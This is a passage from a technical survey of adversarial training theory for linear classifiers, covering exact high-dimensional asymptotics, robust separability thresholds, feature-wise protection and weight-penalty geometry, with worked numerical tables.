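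Results for regression are mixed. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with one normally distributed input, the gap in squared error grew with more data even at ε = 0.05. With inputs drawn from a Poisson distribution shifted to have mean 6, the gap shrank for ε up to 6 and grew for ε of 7 or more. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) finds that adversarial training reduces clean error when there are fewer examples than parameters and increases it when there are many more examples than parameters.

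### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

In the linear-loss results, more data worsens clean loss and improves robust loss. By contrast, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that adversarial training can give a higher robust error than standard training when there are too few examples, in which case more data helps.

The data model is a Gaussian mixture with no noise along the signal. The first coordinate is exactly yr/2, where r is the distance between the classes, and the other d − 1 coordinates are independent noise that carries no information about the label. The adversary can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2. The classifier sign(x₁) therefore makes no errors, even under attack, so the distribution itself does not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

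The learner picks the max-margin classifier for the attacked training data, with w scaled to length 1. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this direction when the data are robustly separable. If n is below d − 1, the learner can separate the training examples using the noise coordinates alone. The largest margin it can get that way, γ, is roughly √(d/n) with unit noise when n is much smaller than d.

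Training with budget ε_train shrinks the signal in the training data to r/2 − ε_train but leaves the noise alone. The max-margin solution weights the signal and the noise direction in the ratio (r/2 − ε_train) to γ. On fresh data attacked with budget ε_test, this gives

robust error = Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test)/γ )

The error therefore rises with the training budget, whatever the test budget. With d = 1,000, n = 50 and r = 12, γ is about 4.4. At a test budget of 4.5, standard training has a robust error of about 2%. Adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 raises the robust error to about 30% and the clean error from nearly zero to about 2%.

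The harm depends on the attack targeting the signal. Clarysse and colleagues call such attacks directed, and extend the theorem to small ℓ1 budgets, where the adversary's best attack is again to use the whole budget on the signal coordinate. An ℓ2 budget would lower the score of every unit-length classifier by the same amount, so it wouldn't change the max-margin solution.

Experiments with neural networks showed the same pattern for visible attacks on the object in the picture. When the attacker could black out a 2×2 square in CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training on small subsets of the data, but a lower one on larger subsets. Another experiment used pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Training against changes in the bird's brightness hurt with fewer than 200 images and helped with more. Training against motion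 blur hurt at 20 images and helped at 50. In the 20-image experiments, adversarial training made predictions slightly less likely to change under attack, but it increased the error on unattacked images by more.

Searching harder for the worst mask during training increased the robust error further on small samples. The theory predicts this because a better-placed mask hides more of the object. Early stopping, a common remedy for overfitting in adversarial training, didn't remove the harm in the bird experiments.

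## Exact predictions for adversarial training in high dimensions

Adversarial training has a closed-form solution for the linear loss, but not for the logistic and hinge losses that practitioners use. Even without a formula for the weights, we can calculate how accurate the trained classifier will be in high dimensions. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi did this for Gaussian mixtures, for convex decreasing losses and any ℓp budget with p ≥ 1.

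### What exact asymptotics means

The exact predictions apply in the limit where the number of examples n and the dimension d both grow while the sampling ratio n/d stays fixed. If d were fixed and n grew, the error in estimating μ would shrink to zero. With n/d fixed, the noise in the weights never averages out, but its total effect becomes predictable.

Plain averaging is the easiest case. Let the noise be isotropic with standard deviation 1, as in the rest of this section, and write V for ‖μ‖₂. In the limit, the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ has a product with μ of V² and a squared length of V² + d/n, so its standard accuracy converges to

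Φ( V² / √(V² + d/n) )

With V = 1 and n/d = 2, the limiting accuracy is 79.3%, compared with 84.1% for a learner who knows μ. The accuracy varies with the random training set, but at d = 400 and n = 800 it is nearly always within one percentage point of the limit.

This kind of result, which statisticians call exact asymptotics, gives the limiting accuracy itself, while Schmidt and colleagues' bounds on sample size leave constants and logarithmic factors open. For adversarial training, this means finding the limits of the three numbers in the accuracy formula: w·μ, the length of w and the dual norm of w. These limits are harder to find than for averaging because w solves an optimization problem that involves every training example.

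### Replacing a Gaussian matrix with two vectors

The main tool is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, proved by strengthening an older inequality of Yehoram Gordon. It concerns problems of the form

minimize over w, maximize over q: q·Zw + ψ(w, q)

where Z is an n × d matrix of independent standard normal entries and ψ is a function that doesn't involve Z. The theorem compares this with an auxiliary problem:

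minimize over w, maximize over q: ‖w‖₂ (g·q) + ‖q‖₂ (h·w) + ψ(w, q)

Here g is a vector of n independent standard normal entries and h is a vector of d, so n + d random numbers replace n × d.

Gordon's inequality shows that the optimal value of the original problem is at most twice as likely to fall below a given number as the optimal value of the auxiliary problem. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved the corresponding bound on the probability of exceeding a given number when w and q range over bounded, closed convex sets and ψ is convex in w and concave in q. Under these conditions, if the auxiliary value concentrates around some number, the original value does too.

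The auxiliary problem can be much easier to solve, as in the classical example of the smallest singular value of Z, which is the shortest length of Zw when w has length 1. The auxiliary problem then has the solution ‖g‖₂ − ‖h‖₂, which is close to √n − √d. For a matrix with 1,600 rows and 400 columns, the smallest singular value is therefore unlikely to be much below 40 − 20 = 20. Only the lower bound follows here, because the vectors of length 1 don't form a convex set.

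Predicting accuracy requires the solution w as well as the optimal value. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the norm of w also has the same limit in both problems if the auxiliary objective rises at least quadratically as the norm moves away from its value at the minimum.

### From the training problem to a few numbers

For a linear classifier, the inner maximization in adversarial training has a known answer, so the learner minimizes the average of ℓ(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_dual). The signed scores yᵢ w·xᵢ are the entries of Zw, each plus w·μ. To bring the problem into the form that the theorem requires, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give each score its own variable vᵢ and add a multiplier qᵢ that forces the two to agree:

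minimize over w and v, maximize over q: (1/n) Σᵢ [ qᵢ( (Zw)ᵢ + w·μ − vᵢ ) + ℓ(vᵢ − ε‖w‖_dual) ]

If any vᵢ differed from the true score, maximizing over q could make the expression arbitrarily large, so each vᵢ equals the score at the minimum. Z now appears only in the product q·Zw. The remaining terms are linear in q, and they are convex in w and v because ℓ is convex and decreasing. The theorem also requires bounded sets, so the proof adds bounds on the variables that are too loose to affect the solution.

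In earlier analyses of ordinary training, the data could be rotated so that μ lay along a single axis. This also works for an ℓ2 adversary, but rotation changes which perturbations an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ adversary can make, so the individual entries of μ matter. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi assume that these entries, multiplied by √d, follow a fixed distribution in the limit. They split w into a part along μ, with signed length θ, and a part orthogonal to μ, with length α, and apply the theorem to the orthogonal part.

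Once θ, α and the dual norm are fixed, the vectors g and h affect the auxiliary problem only through averages over many examples or coordinates. These averages converge to expectations, which leaves a deterministic problem in a few scalars. This problem is convex in the variables being minimized and concave in those being maximized, so a computer can solve it quickly.

The loss enters this scalar problem through its Moreau envelope, a smoothed version defined by

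e(x; λ) = the minimum over t of (x − t)²/(2λ) + ℓ(t)

In the envelope, x can be read as the attacked score an example would get from weights trained without it. Including the example in training shifts the weights in its favor and moves its score from x to t. The quadratic term penalizes this move. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t) with λ = 0.5, an example that would score 0 if left out of training scores 0.5 when included. A larger λ means more overfitting. With unlimited data, λ goes to zero and the envelope becomes the loss itself.

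For an ℓ2 adversary only three unknowns remain. With r = √(α² + θ²) for the length of w, the scalar problem is

maximize over β, minimize over θ and α: E[ e( Vθ − εr + rg ; α/(β√(n/d)) ) ] − αβ/(2√(n/d))

where g is now a single standard normal variable. The first argument of e is the attacked score on a fresh example, which has mean Vθ − εr and standard deviation r. The solution gives the limits

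standard accuracy = Φ( Vθ/r ) and robust accuracy = Φ( Vθ/r − ε )

Other norms need extra variables to track the dual norm. The formulas also allow the training and test budgets to differ. The training budget determines the weights, and the test budget appears only in the final formula for robust accuracy.

### The threshold for robust separability

This scalar problem has a bounded solution only if n/d is large enough. With few examples per dimension, the data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation. Scaling up this classifier's weights drives the training loss toward zero, so no finite w minimizes the loss.

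Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi proved that the change is abrupt. In the limit, the data are robustly separable with probability approaching one if n/d is below a threshold, and with probability approaching zero if it is above. For an ℓ2 adversary the threshold is

1 / ( the minimum over s of E[ ( ε√(1 + s²) − sV + √(1 + s²)·g )₊² ] )

where (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero. Here s is the ratio of θ to α. The formula is easier to interpret in terms of c = s/√(1 + s²), the cosine of the angle between w and μ:

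threshold = the maximum over c of (1 − c²) / E[ (ε − cV + g)₊² ]

This expression follows from the min-max theorem. If w has length 1 and cosine c, its signed score on example i is cV plus noise, and separating the data requires every score to be at least ε. In the auxiliary problem, example i falls short of ε by (ε − cV + gᵢ)₊, so the vector of shortfalls has length about √(n·E[(ε − cV + g)₊²]). The learner can offset this by aligning the part of w orthogonal to μ with the random vector h. That part has length √(1 − c²), so the offset can be as large as √((1 − c²)d). The data are separable if some c makes the offset at least as large as the length of the shortfall vector.

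With no signal and no adversary, V and ε are both zero. The best c is then zero, the expectation is E[g₊²] = 1/2, and the threshold is 2. This matches the classical capacity of a linear classifier, which can fit coin-flip labels on up to about twice as many random points as it has weights.

The paper's general theorem, which covers every ℓp norm, gives the threshold as a minimum over classifiers w, but it should be a maximum because one suitable w is enough for separability. The minimum as written would always be zero. The special cases that follow the theorem use the maximum.

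With V = 1, the formula gives the following thresholds.

| ℓ2 budget ε | Threshold for n/d |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 |
| 0.25 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0.72 |

In the last row, the adversary can make the two class means coincide, so no classifier does better than guessing under attack. But with 300 examples in 500 dimensions, the learner can almost certainly still fit its training set perfectly under attack. Perfect robust accuracy on the training data therefore does not guarantee that robust accuracy on new data will be better than chance.

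In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) concurrently used the same min-max theorem to analyze adversarial training. They conjectured that a threshold for robust separability exists but didn't derive it.

### Training below and above the threshold

When the data are robustly separable, many directions of w reach zero loss in the limit. Gradient descent picks the max-margin direction, as in Clarysse and colleagues' model. The max-margin classifier is the shortest w in Euclidean length that satisfies

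yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_dual ≥ 1 for every training example

Above the threshold, the minimizer is finite. It may not be unique, but all minimizers have the same standard accuracy and the same robust accuracy in the limit.

For an ℓ2 adversary, the threshold formula also gives the accuracy of the max-margin classifier. This classifier's margin is the smallest signed score it gives any training example when w has length 1. The margin equals the largest ℓ2 budget for which the data are still separable, so setting the threshold equal to n/d and solving for ε gives the margin. The maximizing c is the cosine between the classifier's w and μ, and the classifier's standard accuracy is Φ(cV).

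| n/d | Margin | Standard accuracy, max-margin | Standard accuracy, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 68.1% | 71.8% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 72.6% | 80.7% |

These figures are for V = 1. The max-margin classifier makes poor use of additional data because only the examples closest to its boundary determine its position, while averaging gives every example the same weight.

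### What happens as the ℓ2 budget grows

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compared their predictions with gradient descent at d = 400, averaging 100 trials for each point. They drew the entries of μ independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, which makes V close to 1. The predicted and measured accuracies agreed almost perfectly, although the predictions are for the limit of infinite d. Except where noted, the training and test budgets in their plots are equal.

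Against an ℓ2 adversary, the attack budget had no effect on standard accuracy as long as the data were robustly separable. An ℓ2 attack reduces the margin of every classifier with unit-norm weights by the same amount, so the max-margin direction doesn't change. Robust accuracy still falls as the budget grows, because the same classifier is tested against a stronger attack.

Once the budget exceeded the margin, standard accuracy rose with ε, for every sampling ratio they plotted. At very large budgets the trained weights became zero, and the curves stop there. Both the rise and the end of the curves follow from the behavior of the loss near zero. A strong adversary keeps the weights short, so all the scores are close to zero, where a smooth loss such as the logistic is almost a straight line with some slope −k. The average attacked loss is then approximately

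ℓ(0) − k( w·u − ε‖w‖₂ )

where u is the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. If ε exceeds ‖u‖₂, which is about √(V² + d/n), every nonzero w raises the loss and the learner returns zero. Just below that budget, the best direction for w is that of u. Adversarial training therefore moves from the max-margin classifier toward plain averaging as the budget grows. With V = 1 and n/d = 2, its standard accuracy is 71.7% for budgets up to 0.33 and approaches 79.3% as the budget nears 1.22. Substituting the straight-line loss into the scalar problem gives the same limits.

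No method can do better than averaging here if μ is equally likely to point in any direction. The likelihood of the training data depends on the direction of μ only through its angle with u, so the learner has no reason to prefer any direction other than u. In Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's comparison, averaging had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training against an ℓ2 adversary, though usually not by much.

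The improvement in standard accuracy is thus a regularization effect, because adversarial training makes the classifier depend less on individual training examples.

### The fall, rise and fall under an ℓ∞ budget

The results for an ℓ∞ adversary are quite different. Since the largest of d normal entries grows like √(log d), Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi scale the adversary's budget as ε = ε₀/√d, so at ε₀ = 1 the budget equals the standard deviation of the entries of μ. As ε₀ increased, standard accuracy fell, rose and then fell again, with turning points that depended on n/d.

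The first fall happened while the data were robustly separable. An ℓ∞ attack reduces a classifier's margin by up to ε‖w‖₁, so the max-margin solution shifts toward uneven weights, which have a small ℓ1 norm relative to their ℓ2 norm. The entries of μ in these simulations have no sparse pattern, so this unevenness probably just adds error to the estimate of μ, while the classifier still has to fit every training example.

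The rise began once the data were no longer separable. As in the ℓ2 case, the learner then stops fitting every example and starts averaging over them.

The final fall comes from the distribution and would happen even with unlimited data. Adversarial training would then yield the robust Bayes classifier, which soft-thresholds μ. When the entries of μ are normally distributed and V = 1, this classifier's standard accuracy is as follows.

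| ε₀ | Coordinates kept | Standard accuracy of the robust Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 32% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 5% | 66.4% |

A single curve thus reflects all three possible causes of error. The max-margin method performs poorly on separable data, a finite sample leaves noise in the weights, which a moderate budget suppresses, and many useful coordinates are not worth keeping under a strong ℓ∞ adversary.

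Robust accuracy fell almost linearly with ε₀ in the separable regime. Beyond that regime, for some sampling ratios, it unexpectedly rose before falling or leveling off, so the classifier did better against a stronger adversary. This can happen only because the training budget grows with the test budget, since for fixed weights a larger test budget can never increase robust accuracy.

For every sampling ratio, adversarial training had higher robust accuracy than plain averaging once the ℓ∞ budget was large enough. With unlimited data and ε₀ = 1, averaging has a robust accuracy of 58.0% and the robust Bayes classifier has 65.1%.

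Standard accuracy showed the same fall, rise and fall under an ℓ1 adversary, which can concentrate its whole budget on one coordinate. The dual norm here is the largest absolute weight. For plain averaging, that weight is about √(2 log d) times the typical one, so when ε is a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖₁, robust accuracy tends to zero as d grows. Adversarial training limits the largest weights, which kept its robust accuracy well above zero.

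### Choosing the training budget

Training with the adversary's budget is usually not the best choice. With isotropic noise and an ℓ2 adversary, robust accuracy is Φ(cV − ε_test), where c is again the cosine between w and μ. The training budget that gives the highest standard accuracy therefore also gives the highest robust accuracy at every test budget. In simulations by Taheri and colleagues, increasing the ℓ2 training budget always helped, as the move toward averaging would suggest.

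Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the best training budget was finite. Taheri and colleagues found that it was typically larger than the test budget and grew as n/d fell. We saw a similar pattern earlier with soft-thresholding of a noisy average, where a learner with one example had to use a threshold far above ε. A larger budget removes coordinates whose estimated means are mostly noise, and removing them matters less when there is more data.

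Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi likewise found that the best training budget fell as n/d grew. Under ℓ∞ training, maximizing standard accuracy required a budget large enough to make the data non-separable. They did not determine the best possible combination of standard and robust accuracy at a given n/d, or whether any form of adversarial training achieves it.

### Why no double descent appeared

Double descent often appears as a peak in test error near the point where the learner can just fit its training data. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* reported such a peak for adversarial training with squared loss. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi saw no such peak in classification with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budgets. Standard accuracy always rose with n/d, although at different rates on either side of the separability threshold. Taheri and colleagues found the same for standard and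 robust error with the hinge loss, and both errors dropped sharply just after the threshold.

The peak in regression occurs because the weight vector becomes extremely long near the point of perfect fit, which makes the predictions very inaccurate. In classification, the weight vector also grows without limit as n/d falls to the threshold, but accuracy depends only on its direction. For the ℓ2 adversary, the cosine between the weight vector and μ varies smoothly across this threshold.

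More data can still reduce standard accuracy under a strong ℓ∞ budget, as it did with the linear loss. For example, soft-thresholding the average at ε₀ = 2 gives a standard accuracy of 67.9% when n/d = 2, but 66.4% with unlimited data. Double descent can also occur in classification without an adversary if the model is trained on only some of the relevant features, a case that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi mention but don't analyze.

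### How Taheri and colleagues' results compare

The two papers overlap heavily but cover somewhat different problems. Taheri and colleagues also allow any convex decreasing loss and add a ridge penalty proportional to the squared length of w. The penalty keeps the weights finite even when the data are separable, so one set of equations applies at every sampling ratio. With an ℓ∞ adversary, the equations have eight scalar unknowns.

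The analysis also covers generalized linear models, in which the inputs come from a single Gaussian and the label depends on the score that a true weight vector gives the input. The label is either the sign of that score or random, with a probability given by a logistic function of the score. With sign labels, adversarial training barely reduced robust error at a fixed sampling ratio, while more data reduced it substantially.

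For Gaussian mixtures, they simulated the hinge loss with 200 features and averaged 20 runs. The results again matched the predictions closely. Under ℓ∞ training, the effect on standard accuracy depended on the amount of data:

- With very few examples per dimension, the training budget made almost no difference.
- With more examples, a small training budget improved standard accuracy.
- With many examples, adversarial training reduced it.

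Adversarial training has no effect at very small n/d because the attack is too small relative to the margin to change the max-margin classifier much. When n is much smaller than d, the margin is roughly √(d/n) for weights of length 1, while an ℓ∞ attack can lower the score of an example by at most ε₀. This result is compatible with the fall in accuracy that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found for separable data. With many examples, adversarial training reduces accuracy by the amount that the distribution forces on any robust classifier.

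Taheri and colleagues also compare the robust error of trained classifiers with the lowest possible robust error. For an ℓ2 adversary, isotropic noise and the exponential loss, they prove that trained classifiers reach this minimum as n/d goes to infinity, for any training and test budgets below ‖μ‖₂. When ‖μ‖₂ = 1, the weights in that limit are (1 − ε_train)μ, so the training budget ε_train reduces their length without changing their direction.

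### Covariance and noise beyond the Gaussian

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi extend their formulas to correlated noise when μ is an eigenvector of Σ. For an ℓ2 adversary, the standard and robust Bayes classifiers agree exactly when this condition holds, so the paper's ℓ2 results can't show the conflict between accuracy and robustness that arises otherwise. Taheri and colleagues cover general covariance matrices, but their simulations use isotropic noise.

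Both proofs require Gaussian data. Taheri and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise in each coordinate with +1 or −1, chosen by a fair coin flip, and trained and tested with an ℓ∞ budget of ε₀ = 1. The standard and robust errors still matched the predictions for Gaussian noise. They conjecture that the formulas hold for all sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of some normal distribution. Vilucchio and colleagues attribute this kind of universality to random quantities concentrating around their averages in high dimension. A linear score is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is close to normal even if the coordinates are not.

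The agreement applies only to linear classifiers. In the coin-flip model, each coordinate of a clean input is +1 or −1 plus a shift much smaller than 1. Rounding each coordinate recovers the noise exactly, and subtracting the noise leaves the signal yμ. A nonlinear classifier can therefore label every clean input correctly after seeing one training example, while no linear classifier exceeds about 84% accuracy when V = 1. Matching error curves for linear classifiers don't imply that two distributions are equally hard to learn.

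Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi suggest extending the method to random features models, which are two-layer neural networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Without an adversary, such a network has the same limiting behavior as a linear model with extra noise in its inputs. Taheri and colleagues point out that the adversarial case is harder because the worst perturbation has no closed form when the classifier is nonlinear. They propose approximating the perturbation with a linearized loss. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies the course of training and gives exact dynamics for stochastic gradient descent under an ℓ2 adversary.

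## Exact predictions when features differ in strength and exposure

An ℓ2 attack on isotropic data harms every direction equally, so adversarial training has no non-robust features to remove and can help only by reducing overfitting. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) kept the exact predictions in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, but let features differ in how informative they are about the label and how far an adversary can move them.

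### The block feature model

The features fall into blocks, and four numbers describe the features in each block:

- ψ is their variance.
- t is the average square of their weights in the true labeling rule.
- Υ sets how far the adversary can move them at test time.
- Δ sets how far the attack in training can move them.

A perturbation δ is within the budget when the sum of δᵢ²/Υᵢ is at most ε². If every Υᵢ is 1, this is the ordinary ℓ2 limit. The training attack has the same form, with Δ in place of Υ, and the training objective also includes a small ridge penalty.

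As in Taheri and colleagues' generalized linear models, all inputs come from a single Gaussian cloud, and a fixed weight vector w*, the teacher, assigns the labels:

y = sign( w*·x/√d + τg )

where g is standard normal noise and τ is its size. In a two-class mixture, by contrast, the label determines which cloud the input comes from, and the two clouds can be so far apart that few points fall near the boundary. A single cloud leaves no such gap, because the boundary runs through its center, where points are densest.

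As a result, even a perfect classifier has a substantial robust error. With unit variances and no label noise, the teacher classifies every clean input correctly, but an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.2 changes 15.9% of its predictions. These successful attacks all move the input across the true boundary, so none is consistent as Vilucchio and colleagues define the term. Tanner and colleagues also calculate a class-preserving error, which excludes attacks that cross this boundary and falls below the ordinary robust error when data is plentiful.

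### Sufficient statistics, usefulness and robustness

The trained weights w affect the errors only through three averages:

m = w*ᵀΣw/d,  q = wᵀΣw/d,  A = (1/d) Σᵢ Υᵢwᵢ²

Here m measures how well w agrees with the teacher, √q is the standard deviation of the score, and ε√A is the amount by which the attack lowers it. With ρ = w*ᵀΣw*/d,

standard error = (1/π) arccos( m / √((ρ + τ²)q) )

The robust error is the clean error plus the boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier is right on the clean input but wrong after the attack. In the limit of large n and d, eight equations determine m, q, A and a fourth average that has Δ in place of Υ. Tanner and colleagues derived the equations by tracking an algorithm that solves the training problem, and the predictions matched simulations with d = 1,000.

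Usefulness is the average of y(w*·x)/√d, which equals √(2/π)·ρ/√(ρ + τ²). Robustness is the same average after the attack, which subtracts ε√(Υt) from it for a single block. The next table covers three of the paper's plotted settings, with ε = 0.2, τ = 0.05 and Υ = 1. The errors are the limits as n/d grows, calculated from the formulas.

| ψ | t | Usefulness | Robustness | Standard error | Robust error |
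|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.31 | 0.8% | 11.2% |

Doubling the usefulness halves the standard error but leaves the robust error at 11.2%. With so little label noise, the robust error depends almost entirely on Υ/ψ, which compares the adversary's reach with the natural spread of the features.

The training budget doesn't appear in the table because it has no effect in this limit. Tanner and colleagues prove that, with one block, adversarial training changes both errors by at most a constant divided by n/d. All directions are alike except the teacher's, so the trained weights converge to that direction whatever the budget.

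### Which features to protect

With several blocks, the training budget changes the direction of w even when data are unlimited. Setting the gradient of the attacked loss to zero shows that, in each block, w is proportional to

ψ/(ψ + sΔ) · w*

where s is zero without adversarial training and positive with it. Training therefore shrinks the weights of low-variance features the most, unless Δ is much larger for the others.

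Suppose two blocks of equal size have variances 5 and 0.2, the values in Tanner and colleagues' main two-block plot. Let t and Υ be 1 in both blocks, let ε be 0.2, and let the labels have no noise. The next table shows the effect of shrinking the low-variance block's weights.

| Weights kept on low-variance features | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
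| 30% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 6.3% | 10.5% |

Some shrinkage helps against the attack, but dropping the weak features is worse than not shrinking them at all. Each of these features carries little information, but together they determine the label for many inputs near the boundary.

Tanner and colleagues' plot compares a uniform defense with defenses that give either block twice the protection of the other. At large n/d, moving protection toward the low-variance block raised the standard error and lowered the boundary error, so the robust error, which is their sum, could rise or fall. Under the printed settings, the high-variance block is 25 times as useful as the low-variance block, although they describe the two as equally useful.

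They also derive a condition under which a small shift in protection lowers the robust error, which always holds for a weak enough attack. In the proposition as printed, the shift raises the standard error, but differentiating the robust error gives the same kind of inequality only if the shift lowers the standard error. Moving protection toward the high-variance block does lower it. The condition therefore supports protecting weak features less when the adversary is weak, because such an attack does too little harm to justify a loss of accuracy.

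Uniform protection did well in the experiments, and the formula for w explains why. When Δ is the same for every feature, the weights on features with little variance already shrink the most. If Δ were proportional to ψ, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the classifier wouldn't change.

A small test on CIFAR-10 agrees with this. Tanner and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate cars from trucks using principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of pixels. Protection in proportion to variance left the clean error at about 22%, almost the same as without adversarial training. Uniform protection and protection in inverse proportion to variance lowered it to just under 20%. In the model with unlimited data, protection could only raise the clean error, so the improvement on CIFAR-10 probably comes from less overfitting.

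They also attacked the robust and non-robust components separately. On a FashionMNIST task, attacking the non-robust components raised the error from 4.0% to 6.0%, while attacking the robust ones raised it only to 4.3%. This is weak evidence that the two groups differ by nature, because the authors set the cutoff between them by hand to make the non-robust group account for most of the damage.

### When protection costs nothing

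Protecting exposed features does not reduce accuracy when they are unrelated to the label. A classifier trained on finite data gives such features small accidental weights, which an adversary can exploit by moving the features far enough. Adversarial training removes these weights without losing information. In Tanner and colleagues' calculations at high n/d, a large enough training budget reduced the boundary error to zero for attacks on these features. When the attack targeted features that the teacher uses, a single intermediate budget was best, and they recommend finding it by cross-validation.

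Adversarial training resembles a penalty on the weights, but tuning an ordinary ridge penalty doesn't reproduce its effect. Even when Tanner and colleagues chose the best ridge penalty for each training budget, the standard error still depended on the budget. For small budgets, they approximate adversarial training by ordinary training with two penalties, one proportional to √(wᵀDw) and the other to wᵀDw, where D is the diagonal matrix of the Δ values.

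*Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) finds a related equivalence for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. The analysis covers Gaussian mixtures whose features have unequal variances. The two classes can have different covariance matrices if the matrices share their eigenvectors. As d grows, the learning curve approaches the solution of a system of differential equations.

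For least squares with a single cluster of inputs, the robust loss evolves, up to constant factors, as it would under ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both change during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. No constant learning rate guarantees steady progress toward the robust optimum, whereas some do for ordinary least squares without label noise.

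### Matching the weight penalty to the attack

A learner can also choose the norm in the weight penalty. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) derives exact predictions for penalties of the form λ Σᵢ|wᵢ|^r, using isotropic inputs and teacher labels. It compares r = 1, 2 and 3 against an ℓ∞ adversary, tuning λ separately for each. The ℓ1 penalty, whose norm is dual to the attack's, gave a lower robust error than ℓ2 when n/d was small and the attack was strong.

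The advantage comes from the boundary error, which only the ℓ1 penalty sends to zero as n/d goes to zero. The attack budget is again ε₀/√d. An ℓ2 penalty spreads the weights over all coordinates, so ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is about 0.8√d and the attack lowers the score by 0.8ε₀ standard deviations. An ℓ1 penalty leaves at most about n nonzero weights, so the attack lowers the score by at most about ε₀√(n/d) standard deviations.

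With almost no data, any classifier is close to guessing on clean inputs. The next table shows how an attack would then raise the error from 50%.

| ε₀ | Weights spread over all coordinates | Weights on 1% of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | At most 51% |
| 1 | 79% | At most 54% |

The benefit grows with the size of the attack, but in this extreme case it only prevents the classifier from doing much worse than chance.

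Without an attack, an ℓ2 penalty is expected to be best for these Gaussian data. At n/d = 1, the best r moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack grew, so neither standard choice (r = 1 or r = 2) was optimal for moderate attacks. When the adversary could move some features further than others, a quadratic penalty using the dual norm again gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with ε.

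A general bound, which doesn't assume Gaussian data, points the same way. It limits the gap between training and test error under attack and includes the term

ε/(2√n) × (the largest dual norm that the penalty allows)

This term matters most when the attack is strong and there are few examples. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues add that the choice of optimizer matters for similar reasons, since different algorithms favor weights that are small in different norms.

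### The best trade-off at a fixed n/d

These predictions describe particular training procedures. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi left open which combinations of standard and robust accuracy the best learner could reach at a given n/d. The answer for linear classifiers follows from Bayes' rule for the mixture they simulated, which has unit noise and independent entries of μ with variance 1/d.

As in Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound, given the training data, new examples follow a mixture with means ±m, where m is the posterior mean of μ. Here m = u · n/(n + d), where u is the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. This mixture is nearly isotropic, so the best classifier for clean inputs uses m as its weights, and the best classifier against an ℓ∞ attack soft-thresholds m by ε. Thresholds between zero and ε give the best compromises between clean and robust accuracy, because they maximize weighted averages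 of the clean and attacked scores for weights of a fixed length. For ε₀ = 1, the limiting accuracies are as follows.

| Threshold | Standard, n/d = 2 | Robust, n/d = 2 | Standard, unlimited data | Robust, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 50.7% | 84.1% | 58.0% |
| ε/2 | 77.6% | 57.5% | 83.0% | 63.4% |
| ε | 72.6% | 59.7% | 79.3% | 65.1% |

No classifier has a higher expected robust accuracy than the one in the last row, because soft-thresholding gives the robust Bayes classifier for the mixture that new examples come from. If the noise differs between features and the learner knows Σ, the same argument works with soft-thresholding replaced by the convex program that finds the adversary's best shift.

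Adversarial training can reach every point on this curve. Under a strong ridge penalty, a smooth loss is again nearly linear, and the trained weights are proportional to u soft-thresholded by the training budget. To match a threshold of ε on m, the training budget must be ε(1 + d/n), or 1.5ε when n/d = 2. This agrees with the earlier finding that the best training budget exceeds the test budget and falls as the sample grows. The calculation assumes that the entries of μ are normally distributed, and a learner who knew that most entries were zero could do better.

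### Data with a low-dimensional structure

In the models so far, the data vary in all d directions. Real images have far fewer degrees of freedom. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates of about 14 dimensions for MNIST (784 pixels) and about 35 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 pixel values). Their model starts from a k-dimensional mixture in which z is normal with mean yμ and identity covariance. The input is x = φ(Bz), where B is a d × k matrix and φ is a function that acts on each coordinate and rises at no less than some minimum rate.

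They prove that the Bayes classifier's boundary error vanishes for an ℓp adversary with p ≥ 2 if

ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min(B) → 0

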